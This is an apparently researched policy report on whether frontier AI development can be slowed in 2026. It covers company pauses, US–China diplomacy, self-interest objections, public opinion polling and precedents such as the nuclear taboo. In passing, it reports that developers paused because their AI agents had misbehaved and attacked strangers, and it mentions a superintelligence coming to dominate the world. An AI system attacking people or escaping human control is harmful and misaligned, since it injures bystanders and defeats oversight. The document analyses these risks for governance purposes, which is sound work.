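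The releases show that rivals did not visibly join OpenAI's pause. They are weaker evidence that rivals took advantage of it, since Xiaomi had presumably finished training its September model before the pause began and would have released it anyway. Determining whether a rival sped up would require knowing how much computing power it devoted to training in those weeks, which companies don't publish.

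### Whether a joint stop would hold

The events of 2026 show that a frontier developer can stop valuable work for days or weeks, despite real losses, without a law requiring it. Sceptics who thought competition made even short pauses impossible were wrong. In most cases the developer stopped because its own models had misbehaved, and restarted once it judged its own fixes sufficient.

A moratorium would require much more than these stops in training. A company whose agents are attacking strangers has selfish reasons to stop, such as lawsuits, angry customers and possible damage to its own systems. A party to a moratorium would have to keep training paused even when its own models were behaving well and the danger came from someone else's. Of these stops, only Anthropic's delay in November resembles this, and Anthropic chose the length itself.

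The delays are also too short to test anyone's resolve. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six months to a year. A company that leads by three months would lose half its lead in six weeks. A six-month pause, the length requested in 2023, would put it three months behind. Single developers have so far stopped for weeks, not years, as Carlsmith's point about burning a lead predicts.

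Developers have never agreed to stop together, so none of this shows that a joint stop would fail. A company that refuses to fall behind by stopping alone might be glad to stop if its rivals did too, which would make this a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is a small piece of evidence for this. Volunteers in the racing experiment were likewise more likely to play safe after a rival had done so. But admitting an evaluator is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run, and each company was still free to train whatever it liked.

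The most informative trial would be a short joint pause, perhaps two weeks long, with outside inspectors, to test whether each company could verify that the others were complying. American companies might need an antitrust exemption even for a pause this short.

### Washington and Beijing

Amodei's second and third steps need governments, and the two that matter most, the United States and China, turned him down within days. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's mid-September commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's foreign ministry complained about fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

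The Chinese interpretation is understandable. In the same essay, Amodei asks China to cooperate and calls for tighter limits on its chips, and he says openly that he does not want it to catch up. A Chinese official who read it might reasonably conclude that the United States would slow down while ahead and China while behind. For Amodei, the chip controls make a slowdown feasible because they protect the lead that it would use up. A plan that reassures the US government about its lead will therefore tend to alarm the Chinese government.

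The US and Chinese governments were more willing to talk than to slow down. After Xi Jinping visited Trump in late September, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The name is misleading, since the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*), which suggests that it did not see the dialogue as a way to restrain AI.

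The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would share methods of testing AI and create a direct line for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents discussed AI on 19 November, but it is less clear whether their officials held the separate dialogue.

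Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. He also said this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had proposed working together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

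President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new one covers more weapons, but both are about how armies use AI. Neither limits what anyone may build, so neither has yet restrained AI development. Such agreements are easier to reach because generals lose little by keeping a person in charge of a major attack, and they may build some of the trust that a harder agreement would need.

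Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It covers how carefully companies check themselves, not how fast they develop AI. Amodei welcomes it as a step towards evaluators across the industry, and that is probably the most it contributes to a slowdown.

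Washington imposed one binding restraint that autumn, the November rule on rented computing power, which restrains Chinese companies and came three days before the Shenzhen summit. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, but that people would have to watch it carefully. Amodei's speed limit remains a proposal to Congress. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wants to go much further. She has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA.

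### Whose interest a slowdown serves

Many people suspect that the leading companies ask for a slowdown because it would be good for business. Some versions of this suspicion are better than others.

The crudest charge is that frightening talk is advertising. A company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, and Anthropic had an unusual reason to want attention, because it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus by the time of Amodei's first essay. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The second essay appeared 11 days later, and the shares rose by about 7 percent that morning. Tech Trenches, which makes this charge at length, admits that it can't tell how much of the rise came from the essay, because index funds had to buy the stock on the same day.

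A more serious complaint is that outsiders can't confirm the delay. They didn't see the original date for pretraining and won't see pretraining begin, and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic still released the products that earn money this quarter on schedule.

Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A false statement there would have carried legal risks, so the blog Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic really did delay something. Embedded evaluators could settle the remaining questions if they had access to training schedules and were free to publish what they saw. Their findings would be stronger evidence than Anthropic's own claim.

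Others worry about who would write the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulations for frontier developers favour firms that can afford many lawyers and let incumbents shut out new competitors, according to Freedom Bunker. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. A uniform delay also suits the leading developer. If every developer waits 90 days, their ranking stays the same, and the leader keeps its customers without having to work as hard.

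Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead to make choices that fit its mission. The long delay to Mythos supports his claim, and OpenAI's pauses were expensive too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi only partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is left with little choice by circumstances.

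The rule Amodei wants would also hurt companies like his own the most. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A developer that gets this much help loses more by keeping its newest model out of research for 90 days than a rival whose models help less. A company that cared only about its lead would do better to ask for rules that were expensive to follow but let it keep using its newest model for research.

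The charge of self-interest also fits some of the people asking for restraint much better than others. Hinton had left Google before he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and Bengio works at a university. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" presumably own shares in their employers, but a slowdown could make those shares worth less. A company with mixed motives may still be right about the danger. Its motives matter more for predicting what it will do when restraint starts to hurt its business.

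Anthropic will face a similar choice in January, when Google's newer models will have been on sale for two months. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with Anthropic's security.

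## Surveys and research on norms: whether the culture of technology can shift

The companies that paused in 2026 still wanted to build more capable AI. Restraint would have a better chance of lasting if engineers, funders and officials stopped wanting superintelligence, or were ashamed to pursue it. Surveys give a rough idea of how far people are from that now. Research on older norms, especially the one against using nuclear weapons, suggests how such attitudes form and how much pressure they can withstand.

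### What Americans want

Campaigners often cite a poll that the Future of Life Institute commissioned shortly before it published the Statement on Superintelligence. According to the institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" that mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. The pollsters then classed 64 percent of them as "not bought in" to developing it under current conditions.

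Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* shows that this figure combines two answers. Thirty percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 percent thought developers should do so only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe. Most people therefore supported something like the Statement's conditional moratorium, but fewer than a third wanted a permanent ban.

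Some of this support is soft, because people often agree with conflicting options. Nearly three-quarters of the sample supported slow, heavily regulated development and almost two-thirds supported an immediate pause, so more than a third must have supported both. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's own summary, puts the demand for strong regulation first, and that is probably the firmest result. Still, 67 percent of respondents expected somebody to build superhuman AI, and only 23 percent thought something would prevent it.

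Polls with other sponsors and wordings also find a cautious public. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* and *AI that's smarter than humans?* describe two polls commissioned in 2023 by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) report newer results, the latter from a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

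| Source | Date and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vox | August 2023, 1,001 Americans | Slow AI down or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Vox | September 2023, 1,118 Americans | Should regulation aim to prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes |
| Future of Life Institute | September to October 2025, 2,000 adults | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe |
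| Fox News | December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Los Angeles Times | Published October 2026, US adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The opinion polls that Roussel and colleagues cite as a sign of rising alarm are mostly from 2023, and a single poll can't show a trend. The figures of 63 percent in 2023 and 64 percent in 2025 suggest little change, although the questions differed. Fox News has better evidence of a trend because it repeated a question. In December 2025, 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier.

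People give milder answers when asked about AI in general. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults between 7 and 16 October 2025, just after the superintelligence poll, and found mixed views of AI's risks and benefits. People can consistently like today's products and fear what might follow them, but that combination makes a general revulsion against AI unlikely.

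CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 US adults conducted from 16 to 18 September 2026. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down. Very few wanted to stop it completely. Only an arrangement that slowed both countries could satisfy both wishes. A president who opposes a pause and a campaigner who wants a slowdown can therefore each cite public opinion accurately.

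### Builders, officials and China

The people who build AI are less cautious than the public. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower pace, 38 percent a faster one and 27 percent the current one. The AI Policy Institute's poll, a few months earlier, found that nine times as many Americans favoured slowing down as speeding up.

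Researchers may have become more worried since then, but the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" chose to do so, so their signatures don't show what their colleagues think. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 52 percent of people who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, a higher share than in any other group the pollsters listed. Even more of these workers supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. The sample of 2,000 adults also can't have included many AI workers.

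Officials may have more doubts than they admit. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports a survey of American national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. Forty percent saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least ten million people by 2050. Sixty-one percent judged the risk of such a catastrophe to be at or above the most they would tolerate to keep American leadership in AI. The survey closed before the break-ins of summer 2026. The Future of Life Institute supported it, and the announcement gives no overall sample size.

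The institute also notes that its respondents strongly favoured mandatory regulation when they answered anonymously, while few people in their field call for it publicly. The economist Timur Kuran calls hiding one's real opinion under social pressure "preference falsification". In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked stable until they collapsed within months because each citizen had underestimated how many others wanted change. If officials are privately uneasy about the race for superintelligence, a few prominent dissenters could shift opinion quickly. But some uneasy officials may keep quiet because they think falling behind China would be worse, in which case they are not hiding opposition to the race.

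Evidence from China is thin and points the other way. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the population. That year, Nick Corvino and a colleague surveyed about 1,000 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities, which train many of China's AI engineers. Around 80 percent expected AI to do more good than harm, and the students ranked it below nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as a possible cause of human extinction. A large majority did favour government regulation, however. Both surveys are two years old, and neither included a question on whether anyone should build superintelligence.

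### Why support for caution changes so little

Politicians can safely ignore opinions that voters hold weakly. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44 percent of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote, which put it eleventh out of 16 issues. The economy was first, at 84 percent. Respondents could rate any number of issues as very important, so the 44 percent figure probably overstates how many would base their vote on AI.

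Voters also give politicians little guidance. About eight in ten Americans told the Associated Press and NORC that the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority. Hardly any politician would disagree, including those who oppose every proposal to slow AI. Few respondents thought either party was better at handling the issue, so neither party has an obvious way to win votes with it.

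Data centres are the exception. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, reports that voters approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures to limit data centres that November. In the researchers' August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 percent opposed building data centres in their communities, as did 52 percent of Republicans. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, although other issues mattered more.

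This political pressure is real, but most of it has nothing to do with superintelligence. When the researchers asked people to explain their views, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of electricity and water. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. A company could address most of these complaints by building a quiet data centre with its own power supply, and it could still train any AI model there.

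Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from a think tank that opposes most regulation, adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only required approval or changed zoning rules. It also mentions that Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. Google may well have planned the expansion anyway, but local bans are at most a tactical delay, because keeping a data centre out of one town doesn't reduce anyone's wish to build one. The vote may have a larger effect on Congress, where Democrats now have a reason to take up AI regulation.

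### How a norm spreads

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, two political scientists, set out the best-known theory of how attitudes like these become rules in "International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" (1998). A norm, in their definition, is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states or doctors. Successful norms go through three stages:

1. **Emergence.** A few committed people, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments that a familiar practice is wrong.
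2. **Cascade.** Once enough states have joined, others follow with much less persuasion, because they want to look respectable and their leaders want to think well of themselves.
3. **Internalization.** People take the norm for granted. Professions teach it, officials follow it by habit, and hardly anyone argues about it.

Many norms never reach a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that it rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. In their example, the campaign against landmines, about 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December.

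Counting the states that adopt a norm would be misleading for AI, because superintelligence would arrive just as soon if sixty countries without a frontier developer renounced it. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for this by giving extra weight to critical states, those without which a norm can't achieve its purpose. For AI these are the United States and China. The landmine treaty saved many lives even though the United States, China and Russia never joined, because every country that clears its minefields helps. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian invasion more than disapproval.

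A norm against superintelligence is at the first stage of development. Prominent figures such as Hinton and Bengio promote it, but no critical state has adopted it.

The campaign against the slave trade is a more encouraging precedent, partly because the trade was so profitable. Britain banned its own ships from the trade in 1807, when they carried more slaves across the Atlantic than almost anyone else's, and then spent decades forcing other countries to stop. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that this cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income every year for 60 years. They attribute the campaign mainly to religious voters who held the balance of power in Parliament. So a moral movement can make a leading power bear a large expense for decades if the voters who care about it decide elections. Britain also had a navy strong enough to search other countries' ships,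 and Brazil ended the trade in 1850 only after British warships had entered its harbours. Even so, the Atlantic trade lasted until the 1860s, and a ban on superintelligence could not work if it were violated for half a century.

### How deep the nuclear taboo goes

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence explains why the United States and the Soviet Union didn't attack each other, but it doesn't easily explain why the United States never used the bomb against North Vietnam in the 1960s or Iraq in 1991, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, argues in "The Nuclear Taboo" (1999) and in a later book that American leaders came to see using nuclear weapons as wrong and as something a civilized country doesn't do.

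Tannenwald's evidence is the change in how American officials discussed using nuclear weapons. In 1945 few objected to the bomb on principle. In 1953, during the Korean War, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained about a taboo on atomic weapons and wanted to break it down, which suggests that it already constrained him. By 1991 senior officials hardly considered using nuclear weapons against Iraq. Tannenwald gives much of the credit to protest movements and to states without the bomb, which kept nuclear weapons in a separate category when the American government was trying to treat them as ordinary arms. She accepts that fear of escalation and a shortage of suitable targets also mattered, and sceptics think those reasons might have been enough to prevent nuclear use without a taboo.

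In "Atomic Aversion" (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether the American public held to the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Respondents read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria, and American generals could try to destroy it with either nuclear or conventional weapons. Either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on which version a person read.

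When a nuclear strike and a conventional strike were equally likely to work, only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was half as likely to work, about half preferred the nuclear one. Other respondents were told that the president had already ordered a nuclear strike, and close to half of them approved even if conventional weapons would have worked equally well. Those who opposed nuclear use worried mostly that it would set a precedent and that others might later use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. They were weighing consequences, which someone with a true taboo wouldn't do.

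Sagan and Valentino (2017) followed this with a harsher scenario in "Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran". In it, the United States was losing thousands of soldiers in an invasion of Iran, and the president could end the war by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 56 percent of respondents preferred the bombing, which would kill 100,000 civilians, to losing 20,000 more American soldiers. When the bombing would kill two million civilians, 48 percent still preferred it.

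These experiments show that the public would probably not stop a president who had a strong military reason to use the bomb. They are weaker evidence about leaders, who would have to give the order and live with the results. Reid Pauly (2018) studied the records of Cold War games in which American officials and officers played out crises, and found that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Tannenwald's argument was about such people. Leaders can share a strong norm that most voters hold only weakly, but a leader who doesn't share it would face little resistance from those voters.

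The nuclear taboo is hard to apply to AI because it forbids using the weapons and has never prevented anyone from building them. The superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads while the taboo was developing. With superintelligence, the dangerous act may be building it. A norm would have to apply before anyone had seen what superintelligence could do, and its supporters would have no event like Hiroshima to point to.

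### Money, prestige and the safety that sells

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who wrote an early textbook on neural networks, attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 and then declined further involvement. In two essays, he tries to explain why the people building AI are so comfortable doing it, and what might change that.

Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) starts with market-supplied safety, his term for safety that companies have commercial reasons to provide. Early chatbots often insulted people or repeated slurs. OpenAI used human ratings of a model's answers to train it to be more polite and helpful, and this method played a crucial part in the launch of ChatGPT. The researchers behind it wanted to make AI safer, but Nielsen argues that by making AI a good product, they also helped start the race.

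Markets supply safety well when the harm appears quickly and falls on the customer. Nielsen's example in *Which Future?* (2026) is aviation, where deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. Nielsen expects superintelligence to combine these problems. It would uncover dangerous knowledge that is hard to separate from useful knowledge, and nobody could easily trace the resulting harm to one company.

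He therefore thinks that training models to refuse dangerous requests is like trying to make matches that can't start a fire, because somebody will always sell ordinary ones. Societies deal with fire by making the surroundings safer, through building codes, alarms and inspections, which cost the United States about $273 billion in 2014. Hardly any company would pay for the equivalent protection against superintelligence, because most of the benefit would go to others.

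Nielsen argues that "capital reshapes people". AI companies hire people whose views suit them, then surround them with money, interesting problems and admiring friends. As the companies grow, their kind of safety work comes to make up most of the safety work being done, and it's easy to mistake it for the most important kind. He has heard employees of the major companies say that only people who work there can contribute meaningfully to safety. He rejects the more cynical explanation that people in AI simply believe whatever pays them, because several of the most worried researchers have given up fortunes and the unworried ones want to stay alive like everybody else.

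Most of his evidence comes from conversations. AI workers' strong support for unrestricted development fits his account, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that people who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely to choose to work on it. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" are evidence against any strong version of his claim, because they want to slow the race that brings them money and prestige.

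Nielsen doesn't think incentives decide everything, so cultural change may be possible. The number of possible technologies grows so fast as knowledge advances that people will never invent most of them. Which ones they do invent must then depend partly on the ideas and institutions that guide the search. He admires the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project when it became clear that Nazi Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb. Rotblat's departure didn't delay the bomb, but he went on to co-found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. Nielsen believes the conferences helped make the later nuclear treaties possible.

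The problem with this argument is that superintelligence is a capability a great many designs might provide, not one obscure invention among billions. Most possible animals will never exist, yet eyes have evolved independently dozens of times because sight is useful and can be achieved in many ways. Intelligence looks similar. Each company improves its models because the improvements sell, and any of them could arrive at superintelligence without choosing it over something else.

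Nielsen's argument against guardrails also counts against his view of norms. He considers guardrails unstable because they rest on social agreement, while anyone can pursue a deeper understanding of reality without first agreeing on values. But a norm against building superintelligence would also rest on social agreement. The best reply is probably that guardrails have to survive in every copy of every model, whereas the norm only has to bind the few developers with enough chips. That reply holds while chips are scarce, so it defends his view of norms for that period but leaves open whether a norm could last.

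Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher at the same institute as Nielsen, has a different objection. If a single superintelligence ends up dominating the world, he argues, everything depends on whether its makers can control it, so the research Nielsen wants people to leave is the research that matters. Nielsen replies that companies will always pay for plenty of that research, so one more person does more good elsewhere, for example on governance or a slowdown, though he admits he has no complete plan.

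### What might make a shift last

Nielsen expects disasters to "radically change what is realistic", and wants people to have proposals ready when one happens. The history of nuclear testing partly supports him. In 1954 Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected six, and its fallout made islanders seriously ill. The protests that followed helped lead to the 1963 treaty against testing in the atmosphere. But the treaty came nine years after the test, and the superpowers kept testing underground.

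The same disaster can also affect countries differently. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors and shut the last one in 2023, while China stopped approving new plants for about a year and a half and then carried on. If an AI disaster divided two competitors in the same way, one would still be developing AI. The attack on Hugging Face made OpenAI pause, but polls taken afterwards show no obvious jump in public alarm. Changing every government's mind might take a disaster too severe to recover from.

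There is better evidence that a norm needs a clear line. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that armies can agree on "no gas" far more easily than on "some gas", because everyone can see when somebody breaks the rule, and once it is broken there is no natural place to stop. Dulles wanted to blur the line between nuclear and other weapons, and the protesters Tannenwald describes defended it, because both thought the norm depended on it. The Magdeburg experiments, where groups cooperated only when they knew the threshold almost exactly, also support this. It is conjecture that AI has such a line. A FLOP limit is exact but arbitrary, so nobody would feel disgust at a model slightly above it. A ban on AI systems that design their successors without human involvement has more moral force, but developers are approaching such systems by small steps.

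For a norm to last, offenders would also have to lose money and respect. This works in science, where a few funders and journals control careers, and mirror life is a recent example. It's much harder in an industry. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse military drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in February 2025. The protest changed what Google was willing to do for almost seven years, but other companies, including Palantir, took over the work, so the Pentagon could still buy it. Engineers would have more power if they refused at every frontier developer at once, but nobody has tried that.

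There is also little sign that rival states would adopt the norm together. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, has more than 70 members, none of which has nuclear weapons. Scientists can sometimes spread ideas across borders before governments are ready for them, as they did at Pugwash. Since 2023, senior Chinese and Western researchers, including Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety and jointly called for limits on dangerous AI. But Pugwash took six years to contribute to its first treaty, and it's uncertain whether these meetings will influence Beijing at all.

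Finally, the norm would have to outlive the people who first held it. The ban on the slave trade did, and so far the restraint on using nuclear weapons has too. A norm doesn't always weaken as memories of its origins fade. In August 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings of Japan, according to Gallup, but by 2015 only 56 percent told Pew Research Center that the bombings had been justified. Corporate promises have been much shorter-lived. Google's lasted less than seven years, and Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally lasted less than three. A norm against superintelligence would have to last longer than these promises, even as it became harder to maintain, because better methods and cheaper chips would enable more people in each new generation of engineers to break it.
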